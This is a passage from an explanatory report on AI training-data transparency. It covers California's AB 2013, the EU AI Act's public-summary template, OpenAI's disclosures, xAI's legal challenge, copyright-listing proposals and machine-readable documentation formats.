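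Lawsuits can reveal facts about pretraining data that membership inference cannot. In a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including those in Books3. He also described how the company selected, cleaned and tokenised books for training. The public still doesn't have a full list of the books each model was trained on.

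An outside assessor could do similar work without a lawsuit. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would check whether developers had trained only on its data, by replaying parts of their training from saved checkpoints. According to the paper, developers would hesitate to hand over the records because of commercial concerns. An assessor's report should state which stage of training it covered, because an assessor can learn little about the pretraining corpus from a finished model or its tuning data.

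Inspectors can read documents, recognise a translation and ask an engineer why a folder is missing, which no proof can do. But everyone else has to trust the inspectors' account, and the inspectors have to trust that the files they are shown are the ones the developer used. A root published before training would help with the second problem, because the inspectors could hash the files themselves, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the published one. If the two differed, somebody must have changed the files since the root was published.

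## What must developers disclose by law, and does that make them accountable?

Most developers will not let outsiders inspect their training data unless a court orders it. Two recent laws require them to publish a description of it. The European Union's law has applied to new models since August 2025, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces such laws to research proposals for documenting datasets, including a 2018 design for a "nutrition label".

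### California's twelve items

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the law covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works, so a three-person company that adapts an open model and puts it online probably has to comply. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

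Each developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve items. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words and applies to all the company's systems at once.

| What the law requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers |
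| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No direct answer, beyond the mention of partners |
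| 7. Whether it includes personal information | It may |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | It may |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

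OpenAI doesn't name a single dataset, website or supplier. The law requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material or personal information, but OpenAI says only that it "may". OpenAI also gives a date of 2021, which is odd because it had trained GPT-3 by 2020. It presumably counted only systems that the law covers.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) answers the items under numbered headings, which makes gaps easier to spot. But it describes its sources just as generally, as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expected other companies to base their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this level of detail may become normal.

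The law sets no penalty and names no enforcer. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty. Someone would still have to decide how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, because the law doesn't define it.

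### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California's law, the Act comes with a form for this disclosure. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields, which cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market, even if the model is free and open-source. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

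Nobody could enforce providers' disclosure duty for the first year, because the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now request documents, examine models and order corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

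To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires different amounts of detail for different sources. A provider that has licensed data from rights holders only has to tick "yes" and mark whether it was text, images, audio or video, but it has to describe data from its own crawlers much more fully. The form has no field for the data mix, and providers report the size of the text by choosing one of three bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens.

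Providers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any public text dataset with more than 300 billion tokens. It could leave a collection the size of LLaMA's book data (about 28 billion tokens), which included the pirated Books3, unnamed and include it in a general description of the smaller datasets.

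For crawled data, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. The share of the text this list covers depends on how unevenly the text is spread across domains. Suppose a provider crawled 10 million domains, and the second-largest supplied half as much text as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 10%, or one million domains, would cover about 86% of the text. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In this example, a smaller company would list 1,000 domains, covering about 45% of the text.

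The list would help a newspaper more than a blogger. A blog on its own domain is probably too small to appear, and a blog on a large platform would appear only under the platform's name. The list also leaves out every website whose pages the provider got from Common Crawl, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

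### What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before, is far more informative than its Californian summary. It names Common Crawl as a source of text, GPTBot as the company's crawler, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated synthetic training data.

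OpenAI lists types of website in the field for domain names, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but gives no actual domain names. The Commission's notice may have encouraged this by describing the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". But the template gives "example.com" as a sample entry and suggests supplying a downloadable file, so OpenAI's answer seems to fall short.

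OpenAI's list of large public datasets also looks incomplete. The company ticked the boxes for text, images, audio and video, but listed only Common Crawl's text. If none of its public image datasets passed the 3% threshold, it must have used at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets of 3% each would make up only 99%. The same goes for audio and video. That is possible, but it seems more likely that OpenAI left some out.

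The template's question on licensing has two boxes, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to material such as archives. OpenAI describes the private datasets it got from other third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The European Commission had told rights holders in its *General FAQ* to expect "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets".

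The two OpenAI documents are also hard to reconcile. The Californian one puts the start of data collection at about 2018, while the European one dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI may have acquired older pages from somebody else's crawl, but neither document explains the discrepancy.

### The café's page in each disclosure

If the café's web page from earlier sections were in OpenAI's training data, a good document-level record would have an entry for each field in the first column below. The other columns show the closest information OpenAI has published.

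| Field in the page's record | Californian summary | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | No websites | Common Crawl and types of website |
| Date of capture | Since about 2018 | March 2013 to May 2026, for crawled data |
| Language | Nothing | Multilingual, with strong English coverage |
| Licence | Some data may be under copyright | Nothing for individual sources, only a policy on opt-outs |
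| Length | Trillions of tokens in total | More than 10 trillion tokens of text in total |
| Hash | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scores and filter results | "A variety of techniques" | Mentions of quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering |

ChatGPT users can learn from either document that OpenAI may train on their conversations and that they can opt out. In the EU summary, OpenAI ticked "no" for the first question on user data, which concerns conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, so users need to read on to the next question. That one covers the company's other products, and OpenAI ticked "yes" and named ChatGPT and Codex.

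OpenAI's EU summary lists Common Crawl, which has a public index, so a publisher can check whether its pages were in the archive. The publisher still can't tell whether OpenAI trained on them, because OpenAI doesn't name the snapshots it used and filters may have removed the pages. In Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, fewer than 4% of the raw pages remained after processing. OpenAI could answer the publisher's question by searching a record of each training document's URL.

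The novelist can't tell from either summary whether her book was in the training data. A researcher studying bias could learn which older models generated some of the training text and check whether the new model shows similar patterns. But repeating the C4 blocklist audit would require the removed documents, or at least a log of which filter rejected each one.

### Who has published a summary

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched for the EU summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a Microsoft document that resembled one. They scored all five against 242 criteria for transparency and usefulness.

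The summary for Apertus, the open Swiss model, got the best grades, an A and an A+. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure whether Microsoft meant the document to be its official summary.

These grades mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI got an A for usefulness and full marks in most sections, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about that. A photographer reading its summary wouldn't find out whose pictures it licensed. The grades also don't measure whether the answers are true. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* points out that nobody outside the company confirms any of them, and that a provider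 ticks the same box whether it used a little of something or a lot.

The large developers seem to have waited for the deadline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and about seven months after the model's release. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying, each hoping that another would publish first. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by the team behind the grades, lists 46 models for which the team found no summary.

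The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. According to the Commission's notice, the Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. It could therefore act on an empty domain list, but a false statement about one publisher's articles would probably come out only in a lawsuit.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013 around the time it took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, identifies two main arguments. The first is that the law forces xAI to reveal trade secrets, which the company considers a taking of its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The second is that it compels xAI to speak, in breach of the First. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

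The speech argument depends largely on which legal test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which is subject to an easier test. It told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

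On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Popular AI reports that he treated the summaries as likely to be commercial speech, applied an intermediate test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling would leave the constitutional questions open.

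xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could expose trade secrets by showing rivals what data to collect. The concern has some merit, since Ai2 trained many small models to find a good data mix, and a competitor would save money by copying the result. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions of their mix. The sources of web text may not be very secret either, since Open Future suspects that developers all rely on essentially the same public data. The argument is stronger for data that a company has bought or commissioned.

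California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's summary, like OpenAI's, lists only broad groups of data. The state's argument is a good defence of the law, but if California wins by arguing that general descriptions are enough, it may find it hard to demand the names of datasets later.

### Should developers have to list the works they used?

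In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan called for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to respond. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still reviewing the options and that any rule would have to be "workable and proportionate".

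Developers resist this partly because confirming that they copied a particular book would give its author evidence for a lawsuit. In December 2025, a representative of OpenAI urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The representative pointed to the company's deals with news organisations as a sign of growing cooperation (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025)). Such deals help large publishers more than individual authors, who have little to bargain with if they can't find out whether a company used their work.

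California has considered going further with a second bill, AB 412. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill would require developers to document the copyrighted material they train on and give copyright holders a way to find out whether a model used their work. The committee passed the bill in June 2026 by 12 votes to none. In August, senators placed it on the suspense file, where California's legislature holds bills with significant costs, and LegiScan's *CA AB412* lists no later vote.

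The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Mullin (2025), in *California's A.B. 412*, called it "an impossible standard" that could crush start-ups and entrench the largest AI companies. In June 2026, he wrote on Techdirt that developers can't compile the list because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable register of works to compare a corpus with. He added that some owners register works, such as private software, without giving the public any sample to match, and that the copyright status of a picture on the open web is often impossible to verify.

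These objections are strong against the first duty, and they fit the trouble corpus builders have had with licences, but they are weaker against the second. An author who asks about her own novel can supply the text and proof of ownership, so the developer only has to search for it. If the developer has kept a URL and a hash for every document, that search is easy, though it would miss altered copies. The burden would fall hardest on a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, because it has no records of the pretraining data. The EU template deals with this by limiting such a company's summary to the data it added.

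*AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a voluntary code of principles that Japan's government published on 25 August 2026. Companies that accept it publish an overview of their models, including the types of training data and how they collected it. The code also gives rights holders and users something close to a right to ask about training data. A rights holder preparing legal action can name a URL and ask whether the company trained on material from it. A user who generates something and then finds a very similar existing work can ask a comparable question.

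The code applies to foreign companies that offer their services in Japan. A company can decline a principle if it explains why, and the government plans to list companies that tell it their position. Brinsa expects companies with clean data to sign up and those with something to hide to stay away. Pipelines should keep URLs, because a company that discarded them before training could sign the code in good faith and still be unable to answer the URL question.

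A legal duty to list works doesn't guarantee a complete list. In a copyright case in California, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told its lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). A judge can order a company to search again, but someone who reads an implausible summary on a company's website can only complain to a regulator.

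### Machine-readable descriptions

Both laws produce documents for people to read, and comparing dozens of them takes a lot of work. Blankvoort and colleagues found that even the summaries that followed the EU template were hard to compare, because so many fields are free text. Standard, machine-readable formats would make comparison easier.

Croissant is one such format for datasets. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released it in 2024. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence and files, often with a hash for each file, and describes the fields in each record. For a web corpus, a program could read from the file that every document has a field called `url` containing a web address. The addresses themselves stay in the dataset, so the format makes document-level metadata easier to use but can't replace it.

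An AI bill of materials does a similar job for a model. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check for security flaws, with entries such as training datasets, licences and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information developers provide on Hugging Face. They started with 2.9 million models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials from each one's public page.

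Every bill had all its required fields, but this means little because those fields are only the basic structure needed to identify a model. The fields specific to AI, including limitations, safety risks and environmental impact, were often weak or empty. Some of these gaps may be due to the tool missing information that developers had written in unusual places. Even so, the sample should make documentation on Hugging Face look better than it is, because it leaves out the 97% of models with the fewest downloads, which are probably documented less well.

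These bills are reconstructed after a model's release, so they can contain only what its developer chose to publish. Erfan and colleagues mention an alternative, AIBoMGen, which generates a signed bill during training, with hashes of the datasets. An auditor who later received the files could check them against those hashes. As with a published hash tree, this would work only if the developer had declared all its data.

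### Contents or reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that better forms and stricter enforcement would still leave out something important. Orr agrees that the current summaries are vague, and compares them to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater". He also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. In December 2025, the index showed that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially its properties and how companies acquire it.

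Orr mainly argues that even a full list of contents wouldn't be enough. A list can show that a corpus contains few pages from India, for example, but not whether the crawler never found the others, a language filter rejected them or an engineer decided they weren't worth keeping. Each cause would need a different remedy. Developers also tend to describe their pipelines afterwards as a tidy series of steps, which hides the points where somebody could have chosen differently. Orr gives the example of AI companies' crawlers. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which ones they visit first, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

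The history of open corpora partly supports him. People know why Ai2 chose a lenient toxicity threshold for Dolma only because the team wrote down its reason. But contents can be enough to expose a bad decision. The C4 auditors could see from the removed documents that the blocklist had filtered out harmless text, without knowing why Google's engineers had picked it. The contents also matter more to the novelist, since a thoughtful account of how a company selects books is little use to her if she can't find out whether it selected hers.

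Orr's argument is strongest for people who want to change what a developer does next. AB 2013 helps a little by requiring developers to state the purpose of any cleaning or processing. But OpenAI's stated purpose, improving performance and accuracy, would fit almost any filter. A decision log like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would contain the real reasons, with names and dates. The EU's AI Office can request internal documents and might see such a log if a company kept one, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU law requires developers to make it public.
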